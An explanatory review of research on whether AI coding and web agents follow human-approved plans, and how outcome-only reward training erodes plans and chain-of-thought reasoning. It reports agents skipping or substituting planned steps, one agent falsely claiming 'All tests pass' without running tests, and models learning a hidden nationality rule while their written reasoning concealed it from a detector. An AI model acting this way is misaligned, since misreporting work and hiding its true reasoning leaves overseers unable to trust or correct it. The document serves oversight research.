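# Whether AI agents follow approved plans, and how training on results erodes them

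## What it means for an agent to follow an approved plan

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading what each tool returns before taking the next step. People who give agents long tasks often want someone to first write a plan that divides the task into steps or subquestions. The plan is approved once a person, or a process that a person trusts, accepts it as the way to do the task. Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan, and training can affect whether it does, because developers often reward an agent for the right final result and ignore how it got there.

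*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that resolves bug reports. Its standard instructions are to find the fault in the code, reproduce it with a failing test, patch the code, and test again to validate the patch. Some runs had this plan, some an altered one and some none. Nothing enforces the steps. The model picks each action based on its current context, which includes the plan along with error messages and file contents. In one run, the agent opened the faulty file, wrote a test that failed, edited the file, tested the edit, edited again for corner cases and retested. In another, it read some code, patched it and submitted without testing, and the patch did not fix the bug. The grader checks only whether the patch works, so both runs would have received the same grade if the second patch had worked.

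### Planners, executors and rewards

In an agent system, the planner writes the plan and the executor carries it out. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) uses a separate model for each on web tasks. Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps (go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor), and the executor turns each step into clicks. One model can also do both. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one.

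A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before an answer or an action, and it is separate from a plan. Erdogan and colleagues had both their planner and their executor write one, so a single web task could produce a plan, the planner's reasoning about the plan, and the executor's reasoning about every click.

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

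$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

where $x$ is the task and $y$ the answer: one point if the verifier accepts the answer, zero otherwise. Process supervision makes the signal depend on the steps as well, or instead. For a task done in steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it might give each step a score $q$ in the light of the steps before it and add up the scores:

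$$q(s_1) + q(s_2 \mid s_1) + \dots + q(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}).$$

In the coding case, the outcome reward is a point for a working patch. A process reward could add credit for a test that fails on the unpatched code.

### Why approve the structure and grade the result

Step scores take a lot of work to collect, and a model can easily game a badly specified one. Checking only the final answer takes little effort wherever a verifier exists, but *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that, in mathematical problems, this also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) recommended step-level rewards partly because they encourage a model to "follow a human-approved process". Approving a plan in advance and then grading only the result seems to offer some of that benefit with far less work,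 since the person reads one plan and scores no steps.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an early essay on process-based and outcome-based systems, predicted that most systems would end up somewhere in between. For example, the question-answering system WebGPT follows a human-designed sequence (query the web, extract the relevant passages, summarise) but learns its search queries from ratings of the final answer. Ought, a research group then thinking about how to automate literature reviews, had two reasons for wanting human-designed steps. Some tasks, such as forecasting over decades, don't produce outcomes in time to train on, and a capable system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure.

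Coding agents can produce more code than a developer can realistically read line by line. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Experienced developers seem to control their agents through prompts, plan approval and validation instead. Anthropic gives a related reason for Plan Mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. It says users start to stop paying attention to permission prompts when a task takes dozens of actions, so in Plan Mode the agent shows its whole plan and the user approves it once.

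According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who approves a plan can either keep reviewing every edit or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unrecognised infrastructure or appear to stem from hostile content. These checks would probably not catch an agent that dropped the failing test without telling the user.

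The plan may therefore be the last thing a person reads about the agent's method. *Waypoint* (2026) treats reviewable plans as "authorisation artefacts", which a developer can contest before the work begins and compare with the finished work afterwards. Several developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) skipped that comparison. They assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. Reading a plan takes less work than reviewing code, but it is a sound substitute only if the plan determines what the agent does.

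### Adherence and dependence

Saying that a plan governs an agent's work can mean two things. It can mean adherence, which is how closely the steps the agent took match the steps in the plan. Anyone with the record of the run can check adherence, and researchers have formulas for scoring it. It can also mean dependence, which is the plan's causal effect on the work, or how much the work would change if the plan were different. A single record cannot establish dependence, because it does not show what the agent would have done with a different plan.

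An agent may match a plan because it would have worked that way anyway, so runs with the plan don't by themselves show how much the plan contributed. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's instructions, the model Devstral-small still found, reproduced and patched the bug, then validated the fix, in that order in most runs, with some extra activity in between. This was probably because training had already instilled the routine. The number of bugs it fixed fell only slightly.

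An executor may also use the plan while departing from it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four models in the study, yet its success rate fell much further than Devstral-small's when the plan was removed, and its runs then consisted largely of finding and patching the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even if the model does not properly follow it. That seems right, but the size of the drop does not cleanly measure how much the steps mattered, because deleting a plan also shortens the prompt and removes any other guidance in the text.

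Deleting a plan to see whether behavior changes can also understate how closely an agent follows plans. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks with two useful records, A and B, to look up in either order. One model went to A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first. Deleting the A-first plan changed little because the model usually started with A anyway, but the B-first result shows that it follows plans closely.

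By the same reasoning, Devstral-small's orderly behaviour without a plan does not show whether it would follow a plan that differed from its habit. Liu and colleagues observed more directly that when it was told to patch first and write the reproducing test afterwards, it often still reproduced the problem first. This matters to an approver even when the original plan matches the agent's habit. The approver then has an accurate picture of the work, which is useful, but no evidence that the agent will change its behaviour if the approver edits a step.

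### Ways of departing from a plan

Some departures from a plan are sensible. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that plans are resources for action and do not control it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) applied that idea to records of real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. How far a session strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The agents had announced these plans, but nobody had necessarily approved them, and the comparison used broad types of action such as reading and writing. The result doesn't show whether an approver would have objected to the departures, but it suggests that their number alone is a poor predictor of problems and that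 their kind should be examined too.

Skipping a step is the simplest kind of departure from a plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easier bugs, where the report probably contained enough to locate the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Many approvers would accept skipping the test on easy bugs. Some might prefer it, because Liu and colleagues found bugs that models fixed only when they had no plan. With the plan, the models wrote incorrect reproducing tests and then kept trying to satisfy them without making progress. The same researchers suspect that some of the direct fixes came from memorised solutions, which a skipped step can conceal. Skipping validation is harder to excuse, since the approver was counting on that step to catch a bad patch.

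Reordering is harmless if the steps are independent, but in the coding case they are not. An agent that writes its reproducing test after the patch has no evidence that the test would have failed before the patch, unless it runs the test on the old code.

An approver is least likely to notice substitution, where the agent does something other than the planned step but still labels it as that step. On a harder set of bugs, Liu and colleagues saw agents validate patches with the project's existing tests and write no new ones. An approver might allow that, but none would accept what happened in a session described by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The agent's closing report included the claim "All tests pass," but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run.

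Researchers disagree about whether an agent that adds steps to a plan is still following it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small frequently ran the project's existing tests on top of the planned steps. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice, yet it lowers the score on their compliance measure. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, use a checker that allows extra actions between planned steps as long as the planned ones all occur in order. Approvers have more reason to care about extra edits, which often need permission, than about extra reading or testing, which rarely does. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) writes a "change contract" in advance that lists the files the agent may touch, the behaviour to expect and what the agent must leave alone.

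The remaining case is open replanning, in which the agent announces that the plan no longer fits and proposes another. Erdogan and colleagues argue for replanning because a planner cannot know in advance that a search will return nothing, and an executor that blindly follows a fixed plan may fail. An approver may welcome the announcement and still want a say in the new plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for agent systems, allows for this by providing that changes after authorisation may require a new policy check. The system also records actual execution separately from the plan. In Erdogan and colleagues' system, the planner rewrites the plan after every step without human review. An executor could follow each new version exactly and still produce a result that the person who approved the original plan never agreed to.

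### Decorative, vestigial and vacuous plans

A decorative plan has little or no causal effect on the work it appears to describe. Suppose the coding agent posts its four steps, the developer approves them, and the agent then makes the same edits it would have made under any other plan. Its actions may still match the four steps.

Vestigial structure is decorative structure that survives because it was useful, or accompanied reward, earlier in training. For example, an agent at first needs to write a failing test to work out what is wrong. After more training, it recognises the fault from the bug report alone, but it still writes the test and ignores the result. An adherence check would pass this agent at both stages, since only its dependence on the test has fallen. This still counts as erosion, which is a fall in either dependence or adherence during training.

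Ought anticipated the general problem in an essay, warning that starting with a meaningful decomposition and then optimising the whole system for one global metric "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example of where this leads is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Training tuned all of MuZero's parts jointly for reward, so that component need not contain anything a person could interpret as the dynamics of the game.

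A vacuous plan is so general that almost any trajectory would count as following it. An example is "Understand the problem, make the necessary changes, check the result." An agent that read some code, patched it and submitted the patch would only need to glance at its edit to comply. The fault is in the plan's wording, and it can be present before any training starts.

Much of the evidence on how training affects a model's use of written reasoning or plans comes from chains of thought, which are imperfect stand-ins for approved plans. Nobody has approved a chain of thought, and the same model writes and uses it, so training on results can change both the text and how the model uses it. Someone else has inspected an approved plan, and its wording can stay fixed while training changes the model that carries it out. If a model's reasoning stops influencing its answers after training, that is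 evidence that training can stop a model from using text meant to guide its work. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether a model would stop following an approved plan in the same way, or as quickly.

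## Why rewarding results alone can leave a plan unused

An executor receives a task $x$ and an approved plan $z$ and produces work $y$. The outcome reward $R(x, y)$ depends on the task and the work but not on the plan.

Now suppose that $x$ suffices, meaning that the executor can work out what to do from the task alone. Let $y^*(x)$ be the best work the executor can produce for each task. An executor that always produces it earns the highest possible average reward, $\mathbb{E}[R(x, y^*(x))]$, which does not depend on the plan $z$. An executor that produces the same work by following the plan earns the same reward, so outcome reward permits use of the plan but does not favour it.

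The assumption that the task description $x$ suffices can be wrong. The plan may contain information that $x$ lacks, such as an instruction to leave a certain file alone, and the grader may check for it. Or the plan may add no new information but supply a derivation that the executor could not produce by itself. Much of the disagreement over outcome training is about how often models need that kind of help.

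### A plan that works 80% of the time

Suppose that following the plan succeeds 80% of the time, and that a shortcut, such as patching straight from the bug report, succeeds 90% of the time. If the executor follows the plan with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$J(p) = 0.8p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.1p.$$

Training doesn't set $p$ directly. It adjusts the model's parameters, and the simplest stand-in for those is the logit $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for which $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. The gradient is therefore

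$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = -0.1\,p(1-p).$$

This gradient is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training moves the executor towards the shortcut. It is steepest at $p = 0.5$, where it is $-0.025$. At $p = 0.99$ it is only about $-0.001$, because an executor that rarely tries the shortcut produces few runs to compare. With exact gradients and a constant learning rate, adherence takes about seven times as long to fall from 99% to 90% as from 90% to 50%. Someone who audited adherence early in such a run would see almost no change and could easily conclude that the training was harmless.

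The gradient is $(s_z - s_0)\,p(1-p)$, where $s_z$ and $s_0$ are the success rates with and without the plan. If the rates are equal, the gradient is zero, and outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages following the plan (some researchers call such a reward orthogonal). Luck in which runs succeed can still move $p$, but not in a consistent direction. If the plan succeeds more often than the shortcut, the gradient is positive and outcome reward encourages following the plan. Both rates can change during training. A shortcut that works 60% of the time at the start succeeds less often than the plan, but it may succeed more often once the executor has seen a few thousand similar bugs.

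An overseer could add a bonus $b$ each time the executor follows the plan. The gradient becomes $(b - 0.1)\,p(1-p)$, so the bonus must exceed 0.1 to reverse the drift, and a smaller one only slows it. This assumes that the overseer can tell when the executor is only pretending to follow the plan. If the overseer also gives the bonus to a fraction $f$ of the shortcut runs, the condition becomes $b(1-f) > 0.1$. The bonus must then exceed 0.2 if half of the shortcut runs receive it, and no bonus is large enough if all of them do.

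Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set up something close to this example with a model's own chain of thought in place of the plan. They trained Gemma3-1B, a small model, on arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary outcome training, the model repeated wrong guesses more and more often, while its reasoning seldom mentioned them. To test whether the answer depended more on the prompt or the reasoning, the researchers altered the guess in one or the other and compared how much the answer changed. As training went on, the prompt gained influence relative to the reasoning. The model drifted toward the shortcut, as the reward arithmetic suggests, but the researchers had planted that shortcut, so the result is little evidence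 of how often real tasks contain one.

### What records can and cannot reveal

Information theory gives a more general version of the argument. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ be the task, plan and work as they vary from run to run. If the executor sees only the plan, everything it learns about the task must come through the plan, and

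$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

A planner that chooses among four templates can pass on at most two bits, so if the executor sees only the plan, its work can reflect at most two bits about the task. This limit doesn't apply if the executor also sees the task $X$. That is the theoretical case for hiding the full task from the executor, although the bound stops applying as soon as the executor can open the bug report for itself.

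We also can't tell from the bound whether a person could read the information that passes through the plan. *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten version alone. A detector enforced the ban. Training on the final decision taught the model to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and those of the other unfavourably, so the rewritten applications still conveyed nationality.

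When the executor sees both the task and the plan, mutual information computed from past runs can overstate or understate the plan's influence. $I(Y;Z)$ may be large even if the executor ignores the plan, because the plan and the work both depend on the same task. Holding the task fixed, as $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ does, removes this shared effect. But if the planner always writes the same plan for the same task, so that $z = f(x)$, the plan doesn't vary once the task is fixed, and $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is zero even for an executor that follows the plan exactly. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses the same kind of case to reject conditional mutual information as a general measure of causal strength. If one cause is a copy of another, the measure can be zero however strong the copy's influence is.

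In that situation, only an intervention can show whether the agent depends on the plan. The experimenter keeps the task the same, substitutes a different plan $z'$, and compares $P(y \mid x, do(z))$ with $P(y \mid x, do(z'))$, where $do$ marks a value the experimenter has set. Jia and colleagues similarly say that transcripts of chains of thought can be used to estimate whether the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer, but not whether the model needed that reasoning.

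Most planners generate text partly at random, so the same task yields different plans, and this variation works as a weak natural experiment. It covers only the plans the planner tends to write, which may differ little except in phrasing. A positive value of $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is also easy to overinterpret. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that written reasoning can produce a positive value merely because it contains excerpts of the answer.

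### Text that accompanied reward

The 80/90 example explains why an executor might stop using a plan, but not why it would keep writing as though it were using one. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) offers an explanation in the case of chains of thought. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to remove any text that didn't help, but gave up that view after looking at several experiments, including the main one by Arditi and colleagues.

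Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized chat model, to recommend approving or rejecting loans. Their hidden rule was to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. They prompted the model to write an analysis of the application before its recommendation.

On Biddulph's account, training then goes roughly like this. Early on, the model writes an ordinary analysis of income and expenses and happens to approve a Canadian. The reward is high, and the update makes both the analysis and the recommendation more likely, because the algorithm can't tell which words produced the success. Over many such updates the model picks up the rule. It can apply the rule in writing or within a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces each token. While the unwritten version is still unreliable, an analysis that states the rule leads to more correct answers,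 so training favours it. Once the unwritten version works as well, both earn the same reward and training no longer favours either. Whatever mixture of text the model was producing by then tends to stay, even if it no longer helps.

Much of what Arditi and colleagues found fits this explanation. The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when summarising the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both applicants were 65-year-old administrators who spent $1,090 more than they earned. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian but found a relatively high risk of default for the American.

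The researchers also tried other hidden rules, based on attributes such as age, education or net income. After training, the model cited an attribute more often if citing it had previously gone together with correct answers, and less often if it had gone together with wrong ones. The changes were modest, but this is the pattern to expect if training reinforces whatever accompanies reward. Training didn't reward results alone, however. A correct recommendation earned up to 2.0 points, and putting the analysis and recommendation in the required format earned up to 0.5. The format bonus helps explain why the model kept writing analyses, but not what it put in them.

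If the analysis was vestigial, the trained model should perform about as well without it. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the model give its recommendation immediately. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. Biddulph concludes that the model could do the work internally most of the time, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading seems a little generous. Guessing would score about 50%, so without the analysis the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

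In another test from the original study, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose analysis never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old analysis, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its own analysis, even though the reasons in it weren't the real ones. The two results are compatible because the model could often decide without an analysis but still follow one when it had it.

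In the comments, one reader suggested that the model settles on a verdict from the nationality and then uses the analysis to store it. Nothing in training penalised that habit, but the commenter expected it to disappear with longer or noisier training, since relying on the nationality alone is more robust. Nobody in the thread ran the longer training needed to test this. In a follow-up, Arditi let the model add to the old analysis after the switch, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. It fell to about 37% when the second half of the analysis was deleted and the model was free to rewrite it. Another reader thought even 85% was low, because many of the analyses end by nearly stating the verdict.

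Training an executor cannot reinforce the wording of a plan it didn't write, but it can reinforce the behaviour around the plan, such as writing a failing test before the patch or posting a note after each step. These habits may persist after they stop being useful, provided training doesn't penalize them. One commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that a length penalty would remove most vestigial text. Biddulph agreed, but worried that it would also encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the coding case, a penalty on extra steps might also help the approver, who can spot a missing test more easily than one that was written and then ignored.

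### When the task cannot be done without writing

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a good case that a model has to keep using its written steps on hard enough tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A calculation with more sequential steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text. If a task needs such a calculation, a model that stops using its written steps starts to fail, and outcome reward pushes it back to using them. In the terms of the earlier example, $s_0$ is close to zero.

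*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it can run between one readable token and the next. The paper calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds come from the models' design, and a trained model may use far less depth. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that planning needs depth. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard class of planning problems in which actions have uncertain results.

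The ceiling doesn't seem to be rising quickly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which uses a related measure, finds that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models and would probably continue to grow slowly if developers scale up standard transformers. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's present frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. Designs that feed internal states back into the network without turning them into words could increase depth a great deal. The measure ignores ordinary reinforcement learning by construction, however, so it would not change if a model learned to do more within the same depth.

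The strongest version of the argument is a proof that rewarding outcomes can teach a model to work step by step where the task requires it. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle in which the model sees a starting point and the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every size of this puzzle in one step. The researchers prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link.

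The proof requires the training data to include enough easy examples, where the starting point is already near the end of the chain. Without them, the model's behaviour barely changes, even when training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern on systems of arithmetic equations. The model solved 52.9% of hard test problems when trained only on the hardest problems, and 96.2% when trained on a mixture of easy and hard ones. On a version with a single chain of equations, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the natural step-by-step method.

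This is evidence that rewarding outcomes doesn't have to erode structure, but it leaves open how much it protects an approved plan. Ran-Milo and colleagues also show that a model that mostly wanders backwards along the chain but eventually reaches the end can score almost perfectly, so the reward alone doesn't determine the method. Training happened to select the efficient method, but an approver may want something less efficient, such as a second check meant mainly to give a person something to inspect.

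Even if a model needs to write something, it may also not need to write meaningful steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues reply, in effect, that models have a strong habit of using words the way people do because they first learn from human text, but that further training could weaken this habit.

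The biggest gap in the necessity argument is that an executor that needs written steps can write its own. A coding agent can keep intermediate results in its chain of thought, its record of tool calls or, often, a file of notes, and leave the approved plan at the top of the prompt unused. The argument applies to the approved plan only if the executor cannot replace it, for instance because a stronger model wrote the plan.

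### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide the best test of whether difficulty makes the difference, again with chains of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with outcome reward. To measure how much the model relied on its reasoning, they cut it off at each point and recorded how much the probability of the final answer differed from its value with the full reasoning. A score near zero means the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

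The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. The researchers then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. They compared the results using the score above and a second one, which measured whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both scores had ended low, the models without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average. Where either score had stayed high, the models with reasoning did about 18 points better. This is roughly what we would expect if outcome reward preserves reasoning only where it helps.

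On eight tasks where the model had ended up barely using its reasoning, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. Yu and colleagues then started again. They first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, with the final answers left out, and then applied the same outcome reward. With more of these examples, accuracy ended between about 50% and 63%, and the model relied on its reasoning much more. So the reasoning had gone unused on tasks where it could have helped a great deal. The original model apparently didn't reason well enough at the outset for the reward to reinforce anything useful, which resembles the failure in the chain puzzle without easy examples.

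For easy tasks, the vestigial account and the necessity argument predict much the same thing. The model learns to rely less on the written steps, though it may keep writing them if nothing penalises them.

The two accounts differ somewhat on hard tasks. Under the necessity argument, the model should keep depending on what it writes, or depend on it more, as long as the task is too hard to do without writing. Biddulph expects the model to depend on some written steps and not others. When asked about a 20-line mathematical proof, Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five lines at a time in a single forward pass and still write out all 20. Corrupting a line that the model builds on would then ruin the proof, while corrupting one in between might change nothing. Under both accounts, a hard task can also become easy during training, so a test of dependence done at the start can go out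 of date.

Neither account implies that an executor will keep using the approved plan in particular on a hard task. If the executor can write its own steps, its performance on a hard bug would likely drop sharply if it weren't allowed to write anything, but might barely change if someone replaced the approved plan with a different one that also works.

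## Comparing what agents did with the plan they were given

Liu and colleagues studied how often agents stray from their plans in practice by comparing records of SWE-agent's runs with the plan it was given. They used 528 bugs: 497 from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, and 31 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to overlap less with models' training data. They ran the agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a smaller model specialised in coding. Each of the four models tried each bug three times under the standard plan and once under each of seven variants, for a total of 21,120 runs.

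One variant removed the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). Another dropped only the reproduction step, and a third dropped only validation. A fourth added runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, and a fifth added a summary of the changes before submission. The sixth moved the patch ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

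### Scoring a run

The record of a run is a long list of commands, so the researchers wrote a program that assigns each action to a phase. Opening a file counts as navigation. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent edits the code and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests isn't part of the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement).

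Let $P$ be the set of $m$ phases in the plan and $A$ the set of phases in the run. Liu and colleagues define three scores:

$$\text{phase compliance} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{order compliance} = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad \text{phase fidelity} = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup A|}.$$

Here $i_k$ is the point in the run at which the $k$-th planned phase first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order. Phase compliance falls when the agent skips a phase, and phase fidelity falls when it does a kind of work the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores.

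In one run that didn't fix its bug, the agent wrote a reproducing test at step 1, started navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The plan's order is navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, so the first occurrences in that order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. The other two scores are 1, and the overall score is $0.75^{1/3} \approx 0.91$. In another run that didn't fix its bug, the agent navigated, patched and submitted. It covered two of the four phases, so its phase coverage is 2/4. Its order compliance is also 2/4, because a missing phase can't be in the right place. Its overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

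The same formulas give scores for other simple cases:

| What the agent did | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| All four phases, but reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skipped validation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
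| Skipped reproduction and validation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

This agent dropped every test in the plan and still scored 0.63, which looks moderately faithful. An agent that does everything asked and also runs the existing tests scores 0.93, only slightly more than one that writes its test before reading any code. An approver would probably care much more about the test being written too early than about the extra test run, so the three component scores are more useful than the overall one. None of the scores measures quality, so a reproducing test that could never fail scores the same as a good one.

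### Four models, one plan

Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order, but it also did a good deal of work outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (its phase fidelity was 0.99), but it often skipped planned phases or did them out of order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance overall. Someone who approved this plan would have got quite different work depending on the model.

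It is less clear whether following the plan helps to fix bugs. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). Compliance on fixed bugs was slightly higher for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) and slightly lower for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), but chance could easily explain both differences.

These comparisons are not enough to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that following the plan helps all four models. Under several of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote malformed tool calls until the system ended the run. A run that ends early covers few phases and leaves the bug unfixed. If this also happened under the standard plan, compliance and success would be correlated even if following the plan had no effect. GPT-5 mini follows the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it is also less likely to fix,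 and this could hide a real benefit of following the plan.

### What happened when the plan changed

Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 mostly just navigated and patched, as DeepSeek-R1 did. All four models fixed fewer bugs, but each fixed some that it had failed to fix with the standard plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was luck, and the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, in the same order, when the researchers counted only bugs that had the same outcome in all three standard runs. DeepSeek-R1's outcome changed between identical runs on 210 of the 497 bugs, so small differences between plans mean very little in this study.

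When the plan left out the reproduction step, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still wrote some reproducing tests, but less consistently than they did with no plan, so the plan's wording apparently did influence them. Both models also fixed notably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it normally uses failed tests to improve its patch.

Liu and colleagues conclude from results like these that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is poor, because dropping the reproduction step led to malformed tool calls in 349 cases. That looks like a problem with tool use, and it is hard to learn anything about planning from it.

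Adding a step to run the project's existing tests changed little for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which ran them anyway. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, and the researchers think the long test output early in the run led it to repair the test setup instead of looking for the bug. Adding a final summary step barely affected three of the models, but DeepSeek-R1 made malformed tool calls in 413 cases, even though the step came after all the repair work.

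Under the plan that put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small's order compliance on the bugs it fixed averaged 0.75, the score an agent gets for keeping the old order. Its overall score was 0.84, even though it ignored the only change to the plan. The other models' scores are harder to interpret. The labelling program counts any new test after a patch as validation, so if the researchers kept that rule here, an agent that followed the new order would seem to have skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 often did go straight from navigation to patching, and it fixed 196 bugs, compared with 191 under the standard plan, a difference well within the noise.

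Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three.

### Why the agents departed from the plan

Liu and colleagues offer several explanations, which they describe as speculation. The best supported is that training gives each model its own routine, which competes with the plan. This fits well with the runs without a plan and with Devstral-small's failure to reorder its work. But the researchers didn't train any models, and the four they tested differ in size, data and purpose, so the study can't identify which part of their training produced the routines.

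Another explanation is context length. As a run goes on, file contents and error messages accumulate, and the plan may lose influence. The reminders tested this, and the higher success rates are encouraging. However, compliance rose in only one model. If reminders worked by restoring adherence, we would expect it to rise in more, except perhaps in Devstral-small, which had little room to improve. The reminders might simply have returned the agent to the task. None of the eight settings repeated the task without the plan, which would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

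The third explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw the bugs or their fixes during training. On SWE-bench Pro, where this is less likely, compliance fell by 13% on average. Agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bugs, and the DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between reading and patching, often without reaching validation. But SWE-bench Pro is also harder, which could also explain the drop. The comparison includes only 31 of the 266 Python bugs the researchers considered, because they kept only those that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan.

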